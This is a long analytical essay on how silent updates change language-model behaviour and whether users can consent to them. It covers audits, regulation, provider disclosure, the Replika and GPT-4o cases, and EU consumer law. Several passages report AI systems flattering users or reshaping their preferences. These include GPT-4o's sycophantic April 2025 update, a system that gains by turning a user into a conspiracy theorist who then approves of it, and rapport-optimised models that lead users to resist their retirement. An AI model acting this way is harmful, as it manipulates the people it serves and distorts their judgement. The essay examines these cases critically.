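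In September 2025, an audit found that four models invested more in founders from elite universities. A year later, only one of the four was still available to the researcher under the same name. It still favoured those founders, but only about four-fifths as much. The other models' successors also favoured them, to varying degrees, and one did so mainly in deciding whether to invest at all. An employer who relied on the old audit would have known the direction of the bias but misjudged its size.

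*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites several other cases. Naser traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed, although the model's name had not changed. The paper notes that studies like these don't state the smallest change they could reliably detect. This matters because a language model can answer the same question differently without any update. In a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, two versions gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again. A threshold below that level would trigger notices even when the model had not changed.

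Even with good measurements, someone has to decide how large a change in tone is worth announcing. For stroke triage, doctors can base that threshold on the harm a missed transfer would do. There is no similar basis for warmth, and a change that a programmer ignores may matter a great deal to someone who talks to the chatbot every evening. A company could base the threshold on influence, announcing an update if users randomly given the new version made noticeably different decisions from those who kept the old one. That would work only for decisions the company could observe, but it would measure something users have reason to care about even when those decisions have no right answer.

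### What regulators count as a change

European and American regulators already distinguish updates that need a new review from those that don't. In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes a similar rule for US government agencies.

| Rule | Covers | Which changes matter | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Substantial modification" in the EU AI Act | High-risk AI systems | Changes of intended purpose, and unplanned changes that affect compliance | A new conformity assessment |
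| The FDA's predetermined change control plan | AI software that counts as a medical device | Changes the maker has described in advance | The maker follows agreed methods and monitors the results |
| Caputo's "material-model-change trigger" | AI that US agencies use | Updates that amount to amending the rule the system applies | A public process |

Under the EU rule, a provider that extended its recruiting assistant from ranking applicants to choosing employees for redundancy would probably have changed the assistant's purpose and need a new assessment. Regular retraining would not count as a substantial modification if the provider had planned and documented it in the original assessment. An update that gave more weight to career breaks would count only if it was unplanned and affected compliance with a legal requirement, such as those on accuracy or human oversight. Ferrario and Hatherley's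 main criticism is that many updates stay within the approved limits but still change how people should use the system.

The FDA's plans similarly let makers improve a device without starting the review again each time. Ferrario and Hatherley say a plan sets out which changes the maker expects to make and how it will keep the device safe and effective while making them. This suits a system with a measurable task, such as finding tumours. But a plan can list "retraining on recent scans" without anyone foreseeing that the retraining will change the system's advice about elderly patients. Decision-support software that falls outside the definition of a device doesn't need such a plan.

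Caputo starts from a different problem. US agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, of which 445 count as high-impact. Suppose an agency uses a model to sort benefit claims, and an update makes the model reject claims that lack an employer's letter. The effect on claimants is the same as if the agency had rewritten its rules, which it would normally have to do in public. Caputo would require a public process for such an update, and a file for each system recording its purpose, evaluations and versions.

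This rule comes closest of the three to addressing how an update affects people's decisions, and it could apply even if the model's accuracy hadn't changed. The obvious drawback is delay. Caputo's example of slow procedure is an air-quality standard, for which changing one number took three years and involved 700,000 public comments. A model could have several successors in that time. Caputo hopes to limit the burden by letting agencies reuse evaluations across many decisions, but the proposal would still give them a reason to keep an old model longer than they should.

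An audit done on a fixed timetable can remain valid after the model it tested has changed. New York City requires employers to commission a bias audit of AI hiring tools, and the result remains valid for up to a year. Facchini found that none of the four models from 2025 was still available and unchanged a year later, and recommends tying new audits to model changes instead.

A rule requiring disclosure or re-evaluation after an update would need to define a change. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, complain that governance rules often rely on words such as "material" and "substantial" without clearly defining them. They propose three separate triggers for disclosure or re-evaluation, based on a system's capabilities, its measured behaviour and its components. A trigger based on components could catch a rewritten system prompt even if no existing test detected the change.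 It would also produce more notices, including many about changes that no user would see.

### What AI companies disclose

Companies already publish quite a lot about their models. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on 29 questions about versions, records of changes, retirement and safety evaluations. On average, providers earned 44% of the available points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23 out of 37, and Meta lowest, with 8. One researcher did the scoring and the other checked the evidence, so small differences between companies shouldn't count for much.

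Release notes record some updates. DeepSeek's changelog, for example, shows that the company kept the name "deepseek-chat" while upgrading the model behind it. Developers who read the changelog know to test their products again, but they can't learn from it which answers have changed. Some updates, such as the GPT-4o update of April 2025, come without a note in advance.

Developers can better protect themselves from updates by choosing a fixed version of a model. All nine providers offer dated or numbered model names, and five explain how to stay on a particular version. Other names point to whichever model the provider currently recommends, so a firm that builds a recruiting assistant on one of them can receive a new model without changing its own code. Only two providers publish a full list of which version each of these names refers to.

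A model's behaviour may change even if its name does not, since a provider can alter the safety filters or other software around it. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an experiment that used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to evaluate other AI agents. An effect that had been strong in May 2026 was exactly zero in all eight repeat runs in June. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have changed the model without announcing it. That is possible, but a fault in the test could also produce eight exact zeros, and outsiders cannot tell which happened. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that publishes enough information for an outsider to confirm that the model in use is the one in the safety report. Six of the nine providers also have terms that restrict benchmarking or competitive use, which may discourage people from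 checking.

Fixed versions of a model don't last either. Facchini found that providers promise between zero and six months' notice before they change or retire a model, and that they can edit the documents containing these promises at any time. In both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised.

Published rules of behaviour cover some of what accuracy scores leave out. Users can read OpenAI's Model Spec, revised in October 2026, to learn what the company is aiming for, and can complain when a model falls short. But a model can drift from those aims while the text stays the same, as GPT-4o did in April 2025. A manager also cannot work out from the document's general values whether the next version of a model will treat a career break differently.

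Most of this information is also written for developers. The manager didn't choose the model behind her assistant and may not know its name. The firm that sells the assistant can rewrite its instructions without telling her, even if the model version stays fixed.

She can run a small test herself by keeping 20 old applications with the assistant's rankings and resubmitting them every month. Submitting them twice on the same day first would show how much the rankings vary by chance. A larger difference the following month would suggest that something had changed, and she could then reread the applications that had moved furthest.

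## Consent to changes in software that shapes judgement

A manager who resubmits the same 20 applications to her recruiting software every month may find one month that it ranks frequent job-changers several places lower than before. Nobody asked her whether she wanted this change. If the company had asked, she might have struggled to answer, because she couldn't have known how six months of the new rankings would affect her own view of job changes.

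### The conditions of valid consent

The usual conditions for valid consent come from medicine. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) describes how medical ethics moved from the Hippocratic advice to hide most things from patients to the rule that doctors need a patient's permission. Consent is valid if the patient has adequate information, chooses voluntarily and has the capacity to decide. For personal data, EU law also requires consent to be specific and lets people withdraw it at any time. The data rules weren't written for changes in how an assistant gives advice, but it is sensible to ask that consent to those changes also be specific and open to withdrawal.

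An ordinary bug fix easily meets these conditions. Suppose the assistant reads 03/04/2021 as 4 March when applicants mean 3 April, and the company corrects this. The company can explain the fix in one sentence, and the manager can check it against any CV. She is competent to decide, and nobody needs to pressure her, because she already wanted the right dates. The company hardly needs to ask for her consent, but it should still tell her about the fix, since she may have been correcting the dates by hand.

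Suppose the company retrains the assistant and it starts treating frequent job changes as a warning sign. To give informed consent, the manager would need to know which applicants this affects and by how much. The company may not know this itself, because nobody specified the change. Even if the company accurately told her that the assistant now gives more weight to job changes, she wouldn't know how the new advice may change her own standards.

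Her choice isn't very voluntary either. Her employer picked the assistant, the old version disappears the day the new one arrives, and refusing would mean giving up a tool that her department's hiring procedure depends on.

The user's capacity to consent is mostly intact. An assistant's influence on her opinions doesn't make her incompetent, any more than a newspaper's does. There is more reason to doubt the capacity of children, or of someone who turns to a chatbot in the middle of a crisis.

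### Accepting the terms of service

Terms that allow the company to change the service may settle the contractual question, but they don't supply the missing conditions for consent. The customer accepted the terms before anyone had designed the update. The terms permit any update without describing a particular one, and the only way to withdraw is to stop using the product. Pistilli and Trevelin argue similarly that when people's data trains a model, their consent becomes less valid as the system develops beyond what they agreed to.

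Facebook relied on its terms for users' consent in the best-known dispute of this kind. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the News Feed of 689,003 people, showing some of them fewer of their friends' posts with positive words and others fewer with negative words. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock reported in *Experimental Evidence of Massive-Scale Emotional Contagion Through Social Networks* (2014) that people who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand in their own.

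The effect was tiny, but the participants didn't know about the experiment. According to the paper, they had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data use policy when they opened their accounts. After public protests, the journal published an expression of concern that the study might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. Even users who read the whole policy would not have learned that Facebook might hide some of their friends' positive posts to test whether their own posts became more negative.

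### When a change alters the standard for judging it

Even if users had full information and a free choice, the software they had already used could shape which version they preferred. Suppose a company randomly assigns 200 managers to use one of two assistants for six months, with 100 in each group. Version A treats frequent job changes as a sign of unreliability, and version B treats them as a sign of broad experience. The company then shows all the managers advice from both versions. Of those who used A, 70 prefer A's advice, and of those who used B, 65 prefer B's.

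If a company with similar customers polls them before replacing A with B, they might reject the change by 70 to 30. If it polls them six months after the change, they might approve of it by 65 to 35. Customers who started with B might likewise reject a move to A beforehand and approve of it afterwards. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible given the experiments in which people absorbed an AI system's bias into their own later judgements.

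The philosopher Jon Elster studied a related problem in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. Elster called preferences adaptive when they adjust, without the person noticing, to what that person can get. A user may come to like a new version mainly because the old one is gone, so her satisfaction a year later is weak evidence that the change was good.

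People also change their minds because they have learned something. Elster suggested that changes due to learning tend to be irreversible, while changes due to adaptation reverse when circumstances do. A manager who learned from version B that many short jobs are fixed-term contracts should still take this into account after a month back on version A. If her preference switches every time the version does, it is probably habit. A company could test this by moving volunteers back and forth between versions, although a preference can also last because it rests on a mistake that was never corrected.

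L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that a person can't evaluate in advance, because the experience will both teach her something she can't otherwise know and change what she cares about. Paul's main real example is having a child, and her imaginary one is becoming a vampire. All the vampires recommend it, but they judge it with a vampire's tastes. Most software updates are much less dramatic, and the manager can read sample answers from both versions before she chooses. Paul's problem applies better to someone who talks to a chatbot every evening, since she can't tell from a few samples what a year of it would do to her.

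### Three tests for a change

A company could ask users for consent before a change, check whether they endorse it afterwards, or require both. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines mathematical versions of these standards for AI systems that can change what people want.

In their simplest example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone, which scores 0. Bob dislikes conspiracy theories and scores the first showing at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later showing at +100. A system that adds up Bob's scores at each moment benefits from influencing him once there are three showings, because the total is then −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that uses only his final preferences benefits from the first showing. The second system relies on Bob's later endorsement, which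 gives it an incentive to turn him into someone who approves.

Following Bob's initial preferences protects him only because he was not yet a conspiracy theorist when he first used the system. If he had been, the system would have kept him one, even if he later began to change his mind. People can also regret getting what they first wanted. In another example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would dislike the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there.

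Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a stricter standard, which they call unambiguous desirability. Adapted to updates, it says:

for every set of preferences the user could come to have, value of the update ≥ value of no update

The table applies all three tests to four changes. The two middle rows assume that users prefer whichever assistant they are used to.

| Change | Consent beforehand | Endorsement afterwards | Agreement from both standpoints |
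|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting misread dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Flattering assistant becomes critical | No | Yes | No |
| Critical assistant becomes flattering | No | Yes | No |
| Users ask for a harsh "coach" and later regret it | Yes | No | No |

The middle rows are identical even though the changes are opposites. The company can't tell from user preferences alone which change is the improvement, so it needs other evidence, such as whether the assistant abandons correct answers when users object.

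Requiring agreement from both standpoints is the best protection against a company that wants to shape its customers, but it favours whichever version came first, so a company that launched with a flattering assistant would have to keep it. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the standard is very cautious, and in Bob's case it permits only leaving him alone. They compared eight standards, and each either allowed influence that people might not want or ruled out too much. The standard is still useful for changes that can meet it. For example, managers who disagree about job changes would probably all agree that the assistant shouldn't invent a qualification.

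### Replika and GPT-4o

Two companies have changed chatbots that many people were attached to, and the reactions give some idea of what users lose when a chatbot is changed without their consent. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study of both cases by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues.

Roughly half of the users of the AI companion app Replika are in a romantic relationship with their companion, according to *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). In February 2023 the company abruptly removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about children. Adults outside Italy lost it too, and some felt that their companion had rejected them. In another case, ChatGPT moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in August 2025, and users reportedly found the new model colder and less sycophantic.

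De Freitas and colleagues classified 54,861 Reddit posts from the 30 days before and after each update. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. People wrote that their chatbot had "gone" or become "someone else". Of the posts that expressed this kind of loss, about 20% for Replika and 15% for ChatGPT also used mental health terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". These terms aren't diagnoses, and people who post about a chatbot on Reddit are probably keener on it than most users. The study shows that some users suffered, but not what share of all users did.

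GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025. The company gave no notice and restored the model for paying subscribers within five days, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi l'abandon de ChatGPT-4o par OpenAI crée un tollé* (2026). But in September, the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had selected (Wu, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026).

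On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said it had brought the model back because some subscribers needed more time to move their work and preferred the model's warmth. It said it had since used their feedback to improve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day.

The 0.1% figure is weaker evidence of consent than it looks. Clubic points out that 0.1% of 800 million users is 800,000 people. Mint's *OpenAI accused of ‘betrayal', sent ChatGPT cancellation warnings after GPT-4o shutdown* reports that free users had lost access to GPT-4o in August, so if the 0.1% is a share of all users, most of those users could not choose the model. Many of the others may simply have stayed with the default.

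OpenAI has been withdrawing the model in stages ever since. Business and education customers could use it in their own customised versions of ChatGPT until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers kept access for longer, but OpenAI scheduled the earliest version's withdrawal for 23 October, and Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives January 2027 as the end for GPT-4o in the API. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) describes one campaigner's October proposal that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, so that others could run it. He compared this to asking for the finished dish without the recipe.

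Some of the protest was about consent itself. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 posts from the protest's first nine days. Of the 31 posts that used words like "forced" or "imposed", 16 also made claims about rights, choice or fair treatment, compared with about 15% of the others. Those 31 posts were no more likely to express grief. The sample is very small, and people who write about force may be inclined to write about rights anyway. But the result suggests that some users would have minded less if they had been able to choose, even if GPT-5 had been the same.

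### Attachment to the old version

A user's attachment to software is good evidence that changing it will cause harm. A person who loses a companion, or a working method she has spent months refining, is worse off at least for a while, and the company can reduce that harm by giving her advance notice and time to adjust. De Freitas thinks attachment to an AI system can give people a sense of security and isn't a problem in itself, but sees a danger in it because it leaves them vulnerable to the company's decisions.

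Attachment is much weaker evidence that the old version was better. People rate agreeable systems highly, so a version that flattered its users would have produced attachment whether or not its advice was good. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model optimised for emotional rapport can lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, the old version partly created the evidence in its favour. Drawing on research into companion apps, the paper also suggests that the GPT-4o protests can be read as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability.

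That reading fits some of the posts better than others. In Lai's sample, about 27% of posts expressed attachment, while 13% described dependence on the model for work, and some did both. One person had used GPT-4o as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a "huge blow". Wu, who studied 61,846 posts over eight months, found that people's reasons also included whether the replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI had behaved reasonably. Someone who is grieving can also be right that the new model writes worse dialogue, and that complaint can be checked, for instance by asking editors to compare drafts from each model without knowing which is which.

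*What Happens When an AI Companion "Dies"?*, a forum summary of research from the MIT Media Lab, reports that users' distress after an update depended less on the technical change than on what they thought had happened. Some believed that their companion still existed but that the company had trapped or censored it, and they kept trying to restore it. A clear explanation might help these users more than an apology.

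If users are attached to the old version, a company should make the change slowly and explain it. It should decide whether to make the change at all using evidence that doesn't come only from people the old version has influenced. Satisfaction among users of the new version isn't enough evidence either, because that version has influenced them too.

### Objections to asking for consent

A newspaper can appoint a new editor without its readers' consent, even though the new editorials may change how they vote. This is a good argument against a general right to consent to influence, since nobody has a duty to keep giving the same advice. But readers know that a newspaper has an editor and a point of view. Everybody gets the same edition, so rivals can criticise it, and libraries keep old copies. A software assistant gives its advice in private and may advise each user differently, and its old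 version may no longer exist.

These differences support a duty to tell people about a change more than a duty to get their permission. A closer comparison is an accounting firm that replaces an accountant with a colleague who keeps signing letters in her name. Her clients can fairly object to being misled about who wrote the letters, though they can't insist that the new accountant share her opinions.

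Another objection is that safety fixes can't wait. Asking each user before withdrawing the GPT-4o update of April 2025 would have left people exposed to it for longer, and those it had flattered most might have refused. According to Clubic, OpenAI faces several wrongful-death lawsuits, some over people who had discussed suicide with GPT-4o at length. Doctors treat unconscious patients without consent and explain afterwards, and a company can do much the same in an emergency.

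But the exception should cover only the danger. Replika had a reason to protect children, and Italian children in particular, but that doesn't explain why adults in other countries lost the feature overnight. If the company alone decides what counts as an emergency, it can call almost any change of tone a safety measure.

A practical objection is that people don't read requests for consent. Someone who uses five AI products, each updated twice a month, would receive 120 requests a year. She would soon accept them all unread, and the companies would record her agreement to changes she hadn't understood. Asking only about changes that pass a disclosure threshold would help, as long as the threshold covers changes in advice as well as in accuracy.

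### Changing everyone, or testing on half

Facebook ran an experiment that showed some users fewer cheerful posts. Fewer people would probably have protested if it had made the change for everybody. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern in 16 studies with 5,873 people, covering nine areas such as health and education. Participants often approved of giving everyone policy A and of giving everyone policy B, but disapproved of randomly assigning people to A or B to find out which was better.

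Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, disputed the result. They argued that people dislike an experiment no more than its worst condition, and that the original analysis had made it look otherwise. Suppose half of a group rates policy A at 5 and policy B at 1, and the other half does the reverse. Both policies average 3. Everyone may still rate the experiment at 1 because it includes a policy they strongly dislike. The experiment then scores below both policies' averages, and people seem to object to experimentation itself. After correcting for this, they found no aversion to experiments in the seven scenarios they tested.

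*Is randomization repugnant?* (2020), a follow-up by Patrick Heck and colleagues, avoided the problem by asking each person about both policies and the experiment. In five preregistered studies, many people still objected to experiments that compared policies they approved of. The aversion therefore seems real, though far from universal.

Public anger is a poor guide to which changes need consent. A company that gives a new version of its software to a random half of its users can learn how the version affects their decisions. If it gives the version to everyone at once, it exposes twice as many people and learns less, but may get fewer complaints. In Nautilus' *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, Meyer argues that without experiments, decisions rest on the intuitions of whoever is in charge.

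The finding concerns options that people find acceptable, so it doesn't justify every test. Many people would not accept a chatbot that encouraged their anger. *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* notes that social media platforms don't ask users for consent to such tests and rarely tell them about the tests. For sensitive topics, it recommends that researchers obtain consent, or explain the test afterwards if advance notice would spoil it. The recruiting company could tell managers at the end which version they had used and which of their rankings the other version would have changed.

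### Notice and a right to leave

Instead of consent, EU consumer law relies on notice and, in some cases, a right to cancel. Article 19 of *Directive (EU) 2019/770* lets a company change a continuing digital service more than is needed to keep it up to the required standard, if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it. The company must inform the consumer clearly, and the change must not cost her anything extra. If the change harms her access or use in more than a minor way, she must also receive reasonable advance notice in a form she can keep, such as an email. She then has at least 30 days to end the contract free of charge, unless the company lets her keep the unmodified version at no extra cost.

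If a company that sells a chatbot subscription in the EU makes the chatbot less flattering, Article 19 may not apply. If the old version agreed with users so readily that it gave them false answers, it may have fallen below the standard consumers can reasonably expect, and the update would then be a repair.

If the update goes further, such as by praising users' poems less, the company needs a valid reason in the contract. In the Directive's explanatory recitals, the European Union (2019) gives examples such as a new technical environment, a growing number of users and "other important operational reasons". They don't include reducing flattery, but the list is open, so a company would be wise to name accuracy or users' safety as a reason in its contract.

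The subscriber must then show more than minor harm to her access or use. According to the recitals, the test is objective and depends on the purpose of the service and on what is normal for services of the same type. A subscriber who misses the praise from a general-purpose assistant would probably fail, because she can still open the chatbot and use every function. Her case would be stronger if the company had sold the product as an affectionate companion, and stronger still if it had removed a distinct feature, as Replika did.

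An objective test has the advantage of not relying on the tastes of people who are used to the old version. But if most chatbots flatter their users, flattery is normal, and a candid chatbot could look substandard. The test also does little about an update that makes the assistant more flattering, because users would probably like it and few would try to leave over it.

Article 19 protects only consumers, so it wouldn't help the manager, who uses the assistant for work. It can protect people who provide personal data instead of paying. The remedy is to cancel, which doesn't bring the old version back. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, subscribers threatened to cancel, but they couldn't have bought GPT-4o from a competitor.

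### Keeping the old version

If the old version stays available, a user can try both on her own questions and refuse the new one without losing the service. These options supply much of what the manager's consent lacked. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a similar arrangement, in which organisations can turn on older models for a "limited transition period" while they adapt.

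GPT-4o changed several times under one name, so it isn't always clear which version to keep. Wu points out that developers could use the later ChatGPT version under a name that always pointed to the latest release, but OpenAI withdrew that name in February 2026 and never published a fixed copy of that version. The newest fixed version dates from November 2024, so a person who pays for GPT-4o through the API may not get the model she talked to in ChatGPT in 2025.

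Running old models indefinitely is expensive, and some of them have faults that a company shouldn't preserve. An overlap of a few months is more realistic. In three months with both versions, the manager could run one or two rounds of hiring with each and see whether she interviews different people. Three months wouldn't be enough for someone whose attachment took two years to form, but it would give that person time to save their conversations and say goodbye, which one of the people Lai quotes had wanted to do.

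### Acknowledging each model before use

Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, built a platform that asks for consent model by model. *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* (Huijts and Suilen, 2025) reports on a six-month pilot with 300 users. When users first select a model that requires consent, a window blocks the conversation until they tick a separate box for each risk, with no "accept all" button. For one of the Claude models, the boxes covered where the company processes the data, the undisclosed training data, the likelihood of made-up answers and the cost. Users can decline and choose another model, or withdraw consent later using a list of everything they have agreed to.

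This is much closer to valid consent than a clause in the terms of service. The information is specific, a user who refuses can still use other models, and withdrawal takes effect at once. But none of the boxes concerns how a model advises people. A student learns that her data will go to the United States, but not that the model is more likely than another to call her thesis excellent. The platform also asks only once per model, so a provider that changed a model without renaming it might not trigger a new request.

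Fontys could add a box on advice, perhaps showing how the old and new versions answer the same question. Huijts and Suilen admit that giving people information doesn't guarantee better decisions, and they haven't yet tested whether their users' decisions improve. The pilot shows that the procedure works technically, at least for 300 people at an institution that teaches information technology.

### Consulting users

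Wu argues that companies should use people's experience when they decide how to change or retire a model, because a technical successor may not replace what users valued. After August 2025, OpenAI did some of this by responding to complaints about GPT-5 with controls for warmth and enthusiasm in later models. These controls let people choose a tone, so the company didn't have to choose one for everybody.

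A company that consults users through their complaints hears mainly from people with strong feelings. Lai's 1,482 posts came from only 381 accounts. Surveying a random sample of users would be fairer, and the company would learn more if it first assigned them to the old or new version for a few weeks. Changes that both groups favoured would have the best claim to consent. If each group preferred its own version, the company would at least know that a vote couldn't settle the matter.

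A sample of users would still leave out some of the people the change affects. The manager, her employer and the company might all be content with a version that ranks frequent job-changers lower, but the applicants never use the assistant, so they get no update notice.
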